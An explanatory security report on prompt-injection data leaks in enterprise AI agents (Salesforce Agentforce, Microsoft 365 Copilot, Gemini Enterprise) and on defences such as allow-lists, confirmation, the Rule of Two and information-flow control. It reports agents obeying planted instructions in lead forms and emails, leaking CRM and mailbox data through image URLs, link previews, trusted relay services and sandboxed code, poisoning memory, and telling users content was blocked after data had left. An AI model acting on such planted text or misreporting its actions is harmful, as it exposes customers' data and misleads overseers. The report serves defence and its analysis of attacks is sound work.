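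What loads the address depends on where the agent's answer appears. A browser opens a link only when someone clicks it, but it loads images automatically to display the page, so an employee at the example company could release the data just by opening the morning summary. Slack also loads links automatically, fetching the linked page to build a preview as soon as the link appears in a message. Slack's servers make that request, so no setting in the employee's browser can stop it.

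Data can also leave without a web address. An agent with an email tool can send the data itself, and an agent that can edit records can cause the company to send it later. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a 2025 demonstration in which Zenity made Salesforce's Einstein assistant replace customers' email addresses with addresses at a domain the attacker controlled. Any messages the company's staff later sent to those customers would have gone to the attacker. Salesforce said it fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025.

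### Allow-lists, redaction and content security policies

Vendors use allow-lists of servers because an attacker can get around a list of forbidden ones by registering a new domain, which takes minutes. Software can apply an allow-list at two points.

The first is link redaction. Before anyone sees the agent's answer, a filter removes any web addresses that are not on the list. This can protect the answer wherever it goes next, but the filter has to recognize the addresses. Browsers and chat applications each have their own rules for what counts as an address, and if the filter's rules differ from theirs, it may leave in something they will load.

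The second is a content security policy, a set of rules that a web page gives the browser about which servers the page may load images, code and other material from. The browser applies the policy just before making a request, when it already knows the destination, so it does not matter how the address looked in the text. The policy covers only that page, so it does not apply to a copy of the answer in Slack. It also does not normally stop an employee from following a link.

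Neither method controls what the agent does through its tools. To control that, a company can require a person to confirm an action, or use a separate allow-list, such as a list of permitted email recipients. The table compares how far three of these controls cover five exits.

| Exit channel | What sends the data | Link redaction | Content security policy | Confirmation before an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
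| Image in an answer | The browser, when it displays the answer | Blocks it, if the filter recognises the address | Blocks it | No effect |
| Link in an answer | The browser, when someone clicks | Blocks it, if the filter recognises the address | Usually no effect | No effect |
| Link preview in chat | The chat service, when the message appears | Blocks it, if the filter also checks chat messages | No effect | Helps only if the agent posts the message itself |
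| Email from the agent | The agent's email tool | No effect on who receives it | No effect | Blocks it, if the person notices the problem |
| Altered contact details | The company's own later emails | No effect | No effect | Blocks the change, if the person notices the problem |

An allow-list also has to be kept up to date. If a listed domain's registration expires, anyone can register the domain and receive any data the agent sends there.

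### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Noma Security, which sells a security platform for AI agents, reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with web-to-lead switched on. It scored 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS measures a flaw's severity, not its likelihood of being exploited, and counts 9.0 and above as critical. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives an initial score of 9.1.

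SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes a test in which Noma submitted a lead through a public form. Nothing happened until an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. The agent then collected email addresses from the CRM and included them in a request to an outside server.

Salesforce's allow-list should have blocked requests to such a server, but Salesforce had let one of the trusted domains on the list expire. An attacker could have registered that domain and received the data there. The list would have permitted the request, and anyone reading the logs would have seen traffic to a domain that Salesforce trusted.

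According to Nudge Security, another security firm, Salesforce acknowledged Noma's report on 31 July and deployed two fixes by 8 September, 42 days after the report. It took back the expired domain and began enforcing its Trusted URLs allow-list on the output of Agentforce and Einstein. Noma published its findings on 25 September. Salesforce told the news site Salesforce Ben that its patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs".

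Enforcing the list was the more important repair because it blocked every domain not on it. Recovering the expired domain fixed only one entry, and a customer's own list can have the same fault whenever a partner or supplier gives up a listed domain. Neither repair stopped the agent from following commands in a lead.

A customer who relied on Salesforce's own notices could have missed all this, because its *Security Advisories* has no entry between 28 August and 2 October 2025, and none that mentions ForcedLeak.

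### Capsule's findings and the email exit

In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed another Agentforce leak that began in a public lead form. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), the agent treated instructions in the form as trusted and sent lead data by email. Salesforce had already been enforcing Trusted URLs for seven months, but that list of permitted web addresses does not restrict who can receive an email.

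Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described", according to Claw Times, which cites VentureBeat. In that statement, the company did not promise to fix similar scenarios. It also made human confirmation the default for actions that send email, which matters more because it applies to any email the agent tries to send, whatever prompted it.

On 14 August 2025, Salesforce announced that agents would need a person's approval before updating customers' contact details, the kind of change Zenity had exploited in Einstein. On 25 August it added eight more actions, including cancelling orders and resetting passwords, and said it was applying the requirement to all standard Agentforce actions. Yet confirmation became the default for email only after Capsule's finding, so it is safer for customers to check each action than to rely on a general announcement.

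Confirmation also relies on the employee to check each request carefully. Salesforce warned in the same notice that agents would ask for approval more often, and an employee who approves 40 routine emails a day may not look closely at the recipient of the next one. The request is more useful if it shows the full recipient address and everything the agent would send, so the employee can notice a stranger's address or a list of customers.

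Capsule also found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that could let an attacker use a SharePoint form to expose customer data. Capsule reported the flaw, catalogued by Microsoft as CVE-2026-21520 with a severity of 7.5, on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. According to Claw Times, the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. Until Microsoft confirms or refutes this, companies that use Copilot Studio agents to process forms should restrict what those agents can read and where they can send it.

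### SalesBleed and the addresses the filter missed

On 24 September 2026, Zenity published a set of Agentforce flaws called SalesBleed. The attack closely resembles the hypothetical morning request, from the planted lead to the agent's queries for other records. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that the general CRM subagent in Zenity's test environment could read accounts as well as leads.

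The demonstrated attack extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, quotes Zenity's warning that planted text could have requested anything the subagent's record query could reach. In a typical deployment, that includes accounts and contacts. The planted lead also stayed in the database, so each new question about it could trigger the attack again.

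*Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) describes the three faults that SalesBleed combined. The first was in Trusted URLs, the control on agents' output that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. Its filter mishandled some kinds of URL and left them in the output. The agent could then put CRM data in an image's URL, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image.

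Poireault adds that the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the server behind a name. A lookup can carry data to whoever controls the domain, even if the browser never receives an image. Agentforce could also tell the employee that its security policy had blocked the content after the data had left, which gave the employee good reason to think the control had worked.

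The second fault let data leave through Slack's link previews. As with the image, nobody had to click, but this time Slack contacted the outside server, so a content security policy on the Agentforce page could not have prevented the leak.

The third was in a standard action that replies to Slack threads. The agent could post without asking for confirmation, and the post did not clearly identify the person whose session had produced it. An outsider could therefore have used the agent to send staff phishing messages that came from a trusted internal tool. Such an attack could succeed without taking any data out of the CRM system, because a deceived employee might type a password into the attacker's page.

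Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June. Salesforce repaired the address filter on 18 August, according to Poireault, and Zenity confirmed the repair the next day. 三村 and Antipov both report that the Slack repairs took longer, although Poireault writes that the August repair remediated the issues. Zenity confirmed on 20 August that Slack posts now identified who was behind them, and on 21 September that sensitive Slack actions required approval by default. Salesforce therefore took 78 days to repair the filter and 112 days to repair all the flaws, compared with 42 days for ForcedLeak. A company that had connected Agentforce to Slack remained exposed to the phishing attack for a month after the filter repair.

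三村 found no sign in the published material that anyone had used SalesBleed in a real attack. The flaws have no CVE number, the standard identifier that many security teams use to track software flaws, so a team that watches only CVE lists would not have learned of them.

### What the repairs changed

The table lists the Agentforce flaws that Salesforce or the discoverer has confirmed as fixed. SalesBleed has two rows because the address filter and the Slack posts failed in different ways.

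| Disclosure | Entry point | What an attacker could reach | Control that failed | Repair | What the repair left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Public lead form | CRM data, including email addresses | An allow-list that still included an expired domain | Salesforce recovered the domain and enforced Trusted URLs on agents' output | The agent's access to the data, and exits that use no web address |
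| Capsule's finding, 2026 | Public lead form | Lead records | Email actions did not require confirmation by default | Salesforce blocked the reported scenario and made confirmation the default | The agent's access to leads, and the reliance on a person to notice a bad email |
| SalesBleed, data leak, 2026 | Public lead form | Leads, accounts and other records the agent could query | The Trusted URLs filter missed some addresses | Salesforce corrected the filter | The agent's access to the data, and the filter's need to recognise every address |
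| SalesBleed, Slack posts, 2026 | Public lead form | Staff in Slack channels, through phishing messages | The reply action neither required confirmation nor identified the person behind the post | Salesforce added both | The reliance on a person to notice a bad message |

The second column is the same in every row because a lead form exists to accept text from strangers. Salesforce could not close that route without removing the feature, so its fixes concentrated on the ways data could leave.

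### Whether closing exits is a sound strategy

Blocking a route by which data can leave the agent works against every injection that relies on that route, including ones nobody has thought of yet. An allow-list checks only the destination, so it doesn't have to recognise each new wording as a filter on incoming text does. The vendor can also make the fix once for all its customers, as Salesforce did with Trusted URLs. An agent that summarises sales enquiries rarely needs to contact an outside server, so a strict list blocks little legitimate work.

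The Agentforce disclosures are the main reason not to rely solely on blocking the ways data can leave. After Salesforce restricted web addresses, Capsule used email to get data out. Salesforce then required confirmation for email, and Zenity found web addresses that the filter missed and a chat service that fetched them. Other companies' products have had similar problems. Zenity notes that the researcher Johann Rehberger used image loading to take data from a Bing agent in June 2023, and that the technique reappeared in other products, including in the EchoLeak flaw almost two years later.

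A company can put the destinations it trusts on an allow-list, because there are few of them and it chooses each one. But it also has to know every channel through which the agent can reach a destination, and the number of channels grows whenever someone connects a tool or a supplier adds a feature such as link previews. Each channel needs its own control, because an attacker can extract data through any channel whose control fails.

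Suppose that each exit has a control with a 99% chance of being sound, and that the controls fail independently. The chance that at least one of *n* exits is open is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each exit has a control that is 99% likely to be sound, and the controls fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 5% for five exits and 18% for 20. To bring the risk with 20 exits down to 5%, the company would need to cut each control's failure rate from 1% to about 0.25%. These numbers are invented, and real controls often share a fault, but the calculation shows why removing an exit is usually better than putting another filter on it. A removed exit needs no control and can't fail when a supplier changes its software.

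Closing exits also does nothing about harm that stays inside the company, such as a false summary or the Slack phishing in SalesBleed.

These cases are good evidence about the controls, because Salesforce fixed what the three firms reported, but they don't show how often companies lose data this way. The firms worked in test environments, and all of them sell security for AI agents or have an interest in drawing attention to such flaws. Blocking the ways data can leave is a sound way to contain an injection, especially for an agent that has few of them to begin with. It is a poor substitute for limiting what the agent can read, because the next way out that someone finds will expose everything the agent can read.

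If the example company used a separate summary agent without email, chat or spreadsheet tools, data could still leak through links and images in the summary. The company could prevent this by displaying the summary as plain text and having employees open the records themselves in the CRM system. But data could still leak if an employee pasted the summary into Slack, because Slack might turn an address in the text into a link and fetch it.

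### Checks for an Agentforce customer

Administrators should first review the Trusted URLs list. For each entry, they should find out who owns the domain, when its registration expires and why the agent needs it. They should remove entries that nobody can explain and any domain where outsiders can collect data, like the Google Forms domain in the Superhuman flaw. They should repeat the review, because the domain in ForcedLeak was presumably trustworthy when Salesforce added it.

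The company should also test that the list works in its own setup. It can ask the agent to include an image from a test server it owns but has not listed, then check that server's web and DNS logs for a request. It should not rely on the screen, because in SalesBleed Agentforce could report content as blocked after the data had left. If the agent's answers also appear in Slack, the company should repeat the test there.

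An administrator should next list every agent action that can send a message, post in a channel or change contact details, and check that each one requires approval. Salesforce's new defaults apply to its standard actions, and the company recommends that customers set custom actions to require confirmation before doing anything sensitive. Agents built before the defaults changed are also worth checking, since they may have kept the old settings. The administrator should remove any action the agent does not need instead of adding a confirmation to it.

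According to Salesforce Ben, Noma recommends strict validation of every web form field that outsiders can fill in. A question such as "How many staff do you have?" can offer a few fixed choices instead of a text box, so an attacker can't type a command there. The CRM system also has to reject any other value, because an outsider can send data to the form's address without using the page. Most companies will still want one text box where customers can explain what they need, so validation reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

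Leads that arrived before the fixes are still in the database, and the agent may read them again. Nudge Security suggests searching recent leads for web page code, image references and text that reads like instructions, and checking the agent's logs for external links or images in answers it gave while handling a lead. Any match is a good reason to investigate, but a search can miss planted text that looks like an ordinary enquiry.

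Finally, the company should check whether each subagent needs all the objects it can query. If the subagent that handles enquiries can read accounts, as in Zenity's test, the administrator can remove that access or replace it with a check that returns only whether an enquirer is already a customer.

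## Blocking the ways out of an email and document assistant: the Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosures

An Agentforce agent that reads a planted lead must query other records before it has any account data to leak. Microsoft 365 Copilot can retrieve an outsider's email and a confidential document in the same search, so there may be no second query to block. Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers disclosed four sets of flaws that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistants leak confidential data. Microsoft has repaired all four, but some of the same weaknesses reappeared after a repair.

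### One search across mail, chat and files

Copilot searches a user's Microsoft 365 data through Microsoft Graph, a service that connects software to that data. Itay Ravia, whose team at Aim Labs found the first of the four flaws, says a search can cover the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, the company's SharePoint sites and Teams chat history.

Suppose a salesperson at the example company asks Copilot what a customer wants from its renewal. The customer's latest email is relevant, and so are the account team's pricing document and a chat in which two managers discuss how large a discount they would accept. Copilot can load all three into the same context because the salesperson has permission to open them.

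If instructions in the email make the model use the other two without the salesperson's consent, Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". It is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The attacker can reach anything in the context, including earlier turns of the conversation and the names of the user and the company.

### EchoLeak and the four controls it passed

Aim Labs, then the research department of the security firm Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reconstructs the attack from published material. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack, so their technical details depend on Aim Labs.

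The attack began with an email from outside the company, which the recipient did not have to open. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question and the search returned the email, Copilot wrote an answer containing an image address with confidential data in it, and the browser tried to load the image. The attack had to get past four controls, each of which looked sufficient for its own task.

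| Control | Why it seemed sufficient | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | It screens text before the model reads it, so a command it blocks has no effect | The email read like ordinary business correspondence between people |
| Link redaction | It removes outside links from an answer before the user can click them | It missed one way of writing links that the page still displayed |
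| Image redaction | It removes outside images, which the browser would otherwise load without a click | It had the same gap as link redaction |
| Content security policy | The browser refuses to load images from servers that Microsoft has not listed | A listed Teams service would fetch outside addresses on request |

In the last and least obvious failure, the browser followed its policy by contacting only a Microsoft server, but that server then contacted the attacker's. Microsoft needed to know what each of its services would do with an address it received, even though it had good reason to think they were safe places to load images from.

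Copilot also normally cites the sources of its answers, which could have alerted the user to the email. In Aim Labs' demonstration, it did not cite the email, and the user saw at most what looked like a broken image.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives EchoLeak a critical severity score of 9.3. Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring and finished in May 2025, about four months after receiving the report. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

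Aim Labs knew of no setting that customers could have changed earlier to protect themselves. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside communications, and Copilot began to strip some kinds of link and image from incoming text. The first change keeps an outsider's text out of the context. The second covers only particular formats, so it stops helping once someone finds another format that works.

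### SearchLeak and a trusted link

In the SearchLeak attack, which the security firm Varonis found, the victim only had to click a link. The link opened Copilot's Enterprise Search with a request already filled in, which Copilot then carried out. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that email filters were unlikely to block the link because it led to Microsoft's own site.

Unlike an injection hidden in an email, this attack reached Copilot as the user's request, so a model that ranked every role correctly could still have obeyed it. Copilot lacked an earlier control that asked the user to confirm a request that had arrived in a link.

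Two controls on the output also failed. Microsoft's software turned any page code in the answer into harmless plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the clean-up ran. The content security policy allowed that request because it went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A Bing image-search feature then fetched the outside address.

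Copilot searched with the victim's permissions, so the attacker could reach the victim's email, calendar, and indexed SharePoint and OneDrive files. Taler's demonstration took only the subject line of one email, but some services put login codes in subject lines, and a code that is still valid could give the attacker access to another account.

Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. It fixed the flaw on its own servers. Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

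The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports severity scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, although The Next Web found 6.5 in both. The gap comes from whether the victim must act. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) records that they must and gives 6.5, while STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) records that they need not and gives 7.5. The lower figure fits the attack Varonis demonstrated, which requires one click on a real Microsoft link. Such a click is easy to obtain, so neither score should reassure a company much.

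### CoSnitch and an assistant that explained its defences

CoSnitch, which Varonis disclosed in August 2026, affected Microsoft's general Copilot assistant rather than Enterprise Search, but again the victim only had to click a link. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the researchers found the flaw by questioning Copilot. When it refused a request, it gave a reason, which they used to ask a more precise question, until they had a picture of its defences.

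An attacker could obtain only what the victim had shared with Copilot in conversation and the data in any services the victim had linked, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar. An employee who links a work account to a general assistant can therefore expose company data through a product the company never reviewed.

Another part of CoSnitch concerned Copilot's memory, which stores information between conversations. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, text from the page could enter that memory as instructions. These instructions remained even if the user changed their password or signed out everywhere. Copilot lacked a check on what untrusted text could add to this permanent storage.

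Microsoft catalogued CoSnitch as CVE-2026-24301 and rated its severity 8.8. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no evidence of abuse. Microsoft did not disclose what it changed. If the fix only stopped Copilot from explaining its refusals, it would have made the defences harder to study without strengthening them.

### ReLeak and three new exits

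On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works for Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs, which joined the security firm Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives repair dates for all three and cites a Microsoft advisory that customers don't need to take any action. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) gives the same dates but relies on a single news report.

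All three attacks were zero-click and, like EchoLeak, began with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's defences against injection blocked none of them. The attacks used different channels to send the data out.

| What carried the data | Control that failed | Repaired in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An image address in the answer, which Bing fetched | The content security policy, which trusted Bing | 15 November |
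| A link in a document that Copilot created, which Microsoft's background processing followed | Controls on the displayed answer, which did not cover the document's later processing | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot ran | The network block on the sandbox, an isolated environment for running code | 17 September |

The attacks could expose confidential data that Copilot had access to through the user's email, chats and files. Microsoft rated the code flaw critical, with a score of 8.6, and repaired it first. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the code repair took 28 to 50 days and the Bing repair took 87 to 109 days.

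ReLeak was research, though some headlines suggested that criminals were already using it. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls it a "campaign" in the headline, a word that security teams normally use for a series of attacks on real victims. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that Cato built the attacks to find weaknesses in AI systems and develop defences, and Cato knows of no use against real companies.

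That is reassuring but not conclusive, because when Bing fetches an address, the customer's network shows only a request to Bing, so a victim might have had nothing to report. Microsoft is better placed to look for past attacks than Cato or most customers.

### What came back after repair

The table compares the four disclosures. A dash means that the published accounts do not report the weakness in that case.

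| Weakness | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | CoSnitch | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot follows an outsider's text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The injection classifier misses planted text | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| A trusted Microsoft service fetches outside addresses | Teams | Bing | – | Bing |
| Copilot runs a request supplied in a link | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Redaction misses a way of writing links | Yes | – | – | – |
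| Software cleans the answer too late | – | Yes | – | – |
| A newer feature provides an exit | – | – | – | Generated files and code |

The trusted fetching service is the weakness that recurs most clearly. Aim Labs published the list of permitted image servers when it disclosed EchoLeak, and Bing was already on it. After Microsoft closed the Teams route, SearchLeak used Bing, and ReLeak used Bing again after Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak. The last two may or may not have relied on the same Bing feature, but Microsoft had repaired individual routes while still trusting a service that could pass data to an attacker.

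Taler recommends treating any listed server that fetches addresses on request as a possible route for data to leak out. If Microsoft had checked the whole list for such servers after EchoLeak, it might have found the Bing problem a year earlier. Customers cannot do this for Copilot, because Microsoft controls the list, but they can do it for agents they build themselves.

More than one Copilot product was vulnerable to requests supplied in links. Varonis had earlier used the same weakness in Reprompt, an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Microsoft fixed that flaw in January 2026. Taler was surprised that the technique also worked in Enterprise Search, where customers might expect stronger protection. Varonis had reported CoSnitch before the Reprompt fix, so this was not strictly a case of a fixed flaw returning, but CoSnitch remained open for seven months after that fix.

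The gap in link redaction, the late clean-up and the Teams route do not appear in later disclosures. This is only modest evidence that those repairs held, because researchers usually stop once they have one working route, and a fault they didn't need could remain.

The four named cases appear to be only part of the total. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes another "AI command injection" flaw in Copilot, published in March 2026, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records a further disclosure flaw in May. The March record lists versions of the Android app, which suggests that Microsoft cannot fix every Copilot flaw on its own servers, so administrators should also keep the apps up to date.

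### What independent layers achieve

Microsoft's design follows the principle of defence in depth, which assumes that any control will sometimes fail and so arranges several of them so that an attacker has to get past all of them. By that standard, the failure of one control doesn't show that the design is flawed.

The EchoLeak research shows that layered defenses considerably delayed a zero-click attack. Aim Labs first got a link past redaction, but the victim still had to click it. The team then tried an image, which the content security policy blocked. Its first way around the policy used SharePoint and required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site, which many people would refuse. The team eliminated that step only by going through the Teams service instead.

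Layered controls also help with repair. SearchLeak needed three faults at once, and Taler notes that it would have failed if any one had been missing. Microsoft could therefore stop the attack by fixing the quickest one first, then deal with the others. If a company has only one control and it fails, the company has to leave the agent exposed or switch it off until the control is fixed.

If layers fail independently, the protection grows quickly. Suppose four controls each miss 10% of attacks, and a miss by one says nothing about the others. The share of attacks that passes all four is

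0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. No individual control has to be especially good.

### When layers share an assumption

Copilot's layers of defense were not independent. In EchoLeak, link redaction and image redaction had the same gap, so an attacker who found it could bypass both. In SearchLeak, two different controls relied on the assumption that a Microsoft address is harmless. Email filters would have passed the link because it led to a Microsoft site, and the content security policy passed the image request because it went to Bing.

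ReLeak exposed a broader assumption that data leaves through the answer shown on screen. Redaction, clean-up and the content security policy all protect that answer. But code running in a sandbox can contact a server without displaying anything, and background software can open a document without a browser. Using all three controls protects against these routes no better than using one.

The calculation changes a lot if even a few attacks exploit a shared assumption. Keep the four controls and let each still miss 10% of attacks overall. Now suppose that 1% of attacks get past all four at once because they exploit something the controls have in common. For each control to miss 10% in total, it must miss about 9.09% of the remaining attacks. If those misses are independent, the share that passes all four is

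0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909⁴ ≈ 0.0101

or about 101 in 10,000, instead of one.

| Controls | Attacks that succeed, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Four independent controls | 1 |
| Four controls with a shared weakness | 101 |
| The same four, plus a fifth with the same weakness | 100 |
| The same four, plus a fifth that fails independently | 10 |

The numbers are invented, but the last two rows apply to any real purchase. Testing each control on its own would show the same 10% failure rate in every row, so a buyer cannot use those tests alone to tell a useful fifth control from a nearly useless one. The buyer has to ask what would make the new control fail, and whether the existing controls would fail for the same reason.

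The calculation also treats attacks as a random mixture, which overstates how well the defenses work, because an attacker can reuse any message that passes all four controls until the vendor makes a fix. More than a year after EchoLeak, Cato compared it with ReLeak and concluded that "too little progress has been made." Cato has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the repeated use of Bing supports it.

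### Adding a layer that fails differently

Reddy and Gujral rate eight kinds of defence against the steps of EchoLeak. They expect a strict content security policy to stop the image request, the use of a trusted service and the final leak. The ratings apply only to attacks like EchoLeak and are theoretical, since Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments. The file and code routes in ReLeak would have avoided even a perfect content security policy for the page.

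Another of their proposals restricts text by who wrote it instead of blocking the ways data can leave. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside material only when the user asked for it. If email from unknown senders never contributed to answers about internal projects, they write, "EchoLeak fails by design." The same rule should have stopped all three ReLeak attacks, including those that used ways out nobody had found in 2025.

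Keeping external email and internal data apart has a drawback, because much office work combines them. A salesperson who asks about a renewal, for example, needs the customer's email and the internal price list in one answer. Under such a rule, the salesperson would have to ask two questions and compare the results, and some people would find that Copilot no longer saved them time.

Microsoft's option to stop Copilot from processing external email, still in preview, is a blunter version of the same idea. It could have kept the planted email out of the context in EchoLeak and ReLeak, but it would have done nothing about SearchLeak or CoSnitch, where the attacker's text arrived in a link. Excluding labelled files from Copilot still lets an attacker's text in, but it prevents Copilot from leaking those files by any route.

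Those two settings would protect the example company more than another filter on Copilot's answers would. The company could block Copilot from using external email for the finance director and others whose accounts reach the most data, and exclude price lists and salary files from Copilot for everyone. Sales staff could then still use Copilot with customers' emails. A successful attack on one of them could expose a lot of other data, but not the excluded files.

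### The same pattern at Google

A flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise suggests that the main problem extends beyond Microsoft and its long list of trusted services. In December 2025 Noma Security, the firm that found ForcedLeak, disclosed a zero-click attack it called GeminiJack. An outsider could plant text in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, Gemini Enterprise retrieved the text alongside the company's own data, and an image in the answer carried some of that data out.

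The attack on Gemini Enterprise closely resembles EchoLeak. Both assistants used an employee's access rights to search outsiders' text and internal documents together, and both attacks relied on the browser to load an image. Google went beyond correcting a filter and changed how Gemini Enterprise worked with the systems that index and retrieve data. It also separated the product from Vertex AI Search, a related Google search service.

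The assistant in the email app Superhuman had a similar flaw, since it trusted a Google domain where anyone could collect data. Three vendors therefore made the same mistake of trusting a destination or a retrieved text because of where it appeared to belong. The sample is too small to rank them. Copilot has the most disclosures here, but researchers at Varonis and Cato have each examined it repeatedly, and a less thoroughly tested assistant may have just as many ways for data to leak out.

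## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions about data

EchoLeak and GeminiJack worked because one model read an outsider's text together with confidential data, then wrote an answer that could carry the data out. A company that builds or configures its own agents can prevent that combination. The simplest way is to remove one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. A more precise way is to use ordinary code to track where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and to check both before the agent acts.

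### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Because the rule covers changes to systems as well as the ways for data to get out that Willison's version addresses, it also limits attacks that delete or alter records.

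The rule forbids an agent with all three properties from working on its own. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to check them. A session means one context, so the company can also comply by starting a new session with an empty context.

The example company could follow the rule in three ways.

| What the company removes | How | What it gives up |
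|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The agent reads only fields that staff wrote | Summaries of enquiries |
| Private data | The agent reads enquiries but no accounts or invoices | Any note of which enquirers are customers |
| Changes and outside communication | The agent reads both and shows the employee plain text | Emails, record updates and links |

Removing outside communication suits the morning summary best. But if the employee then asks the agent to email one of the enquirers, the agent needs a new session or a person's approval. Meta does allow a one-way switch within a session, so an agent could search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

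The rule is easy to apply at the design stage and doesn't require anyone to judge whether a text is malicious. It is also crude, because it treats emailing a customer their own invoice the same as emailing it to a stranger. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes 11 researchers who accept a similar trade-off. Their designs protect agents by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks.

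### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, can tell those two emails apart. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, explains how to apply it to agents in three steps. Software first labels every piece of data the agent takes in. When the agent produces something new from that data, the software works out a label for the result. Before each tool call, a separate program reads the labels and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

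Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define how labels combine. Let R(*x*) be the set of people who may read a value *x*, and W(*x*) the set of people who could have written to it. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

R(*z*) = R(*x*) ∩ R(*y*)

W(*z*) = W(*x*) ∪ W(*y*)

When data from two sources is combined, only people who could read both sources may read the result, and anyone who could write to either source could have influenced it. The software cannot determine which parts of its context a model used, so it treats the model's output as coming from the whole context.

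*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests for tool calls as sufficient for most practical purposes. Let *S* be the recipients of some data *x*, *c* the context in which the model chose the call, and *T* the people whose text the company trusts to direct the agent.

- Permitted flow: every recipient may already read the data, so *S* ⊆ R(*x*).
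- Trusted action: only trusted people could have written to the context, so W(*c*) ⊆ *T*.

A tool that changes records must pass the trusted-action test, which checks that untrusted text could not have influenced the call. A tool that sends data out must pass either that test or a second one, which checks that the recipients already have access to the data. A salesperson can therefore open a new session and have the agent email a price list to a customer who has never seen it, because nobody else could have prompted the call. Once the agent has read a website enquiry, it can send the price list only to people who already have access to it.

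The labels also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. After the agent reads both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could have replied without asking.

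### The morning request with labels

A salesperson at the example company asks for the usual summary, and one of the enquiries contains a command to send account data to an outsider. The values would have these labels.

| Value | Who may read it | Who could have written to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and request | Anyone | The operator and the salesperson |
| Website enquiries | All sales staff | Anyone on the internet |
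| Account records of existing customers | The salesperson and their manager | Staff, and customers whose emails ended up there |
| Everything combined | The salesperson and their manager | Anyone on the internet |

The checks then work as follows.

1. The agent asks for the new enquiries. The context contains only trusted text, and the software allows the call.
2. The agent asks for account records, possibly because the planted command told it to. The context is now untrusted, but the call only reads data inside the company, so the software allows it.
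3. The agent tries to email the records to the outsider. The software refuses, because the outsider is not a permitted reader and the context contains text that anyone could have written. The call fails both tests.
4. The agent shows the summary to the salesperson, who may read everything in it. The software allows this.

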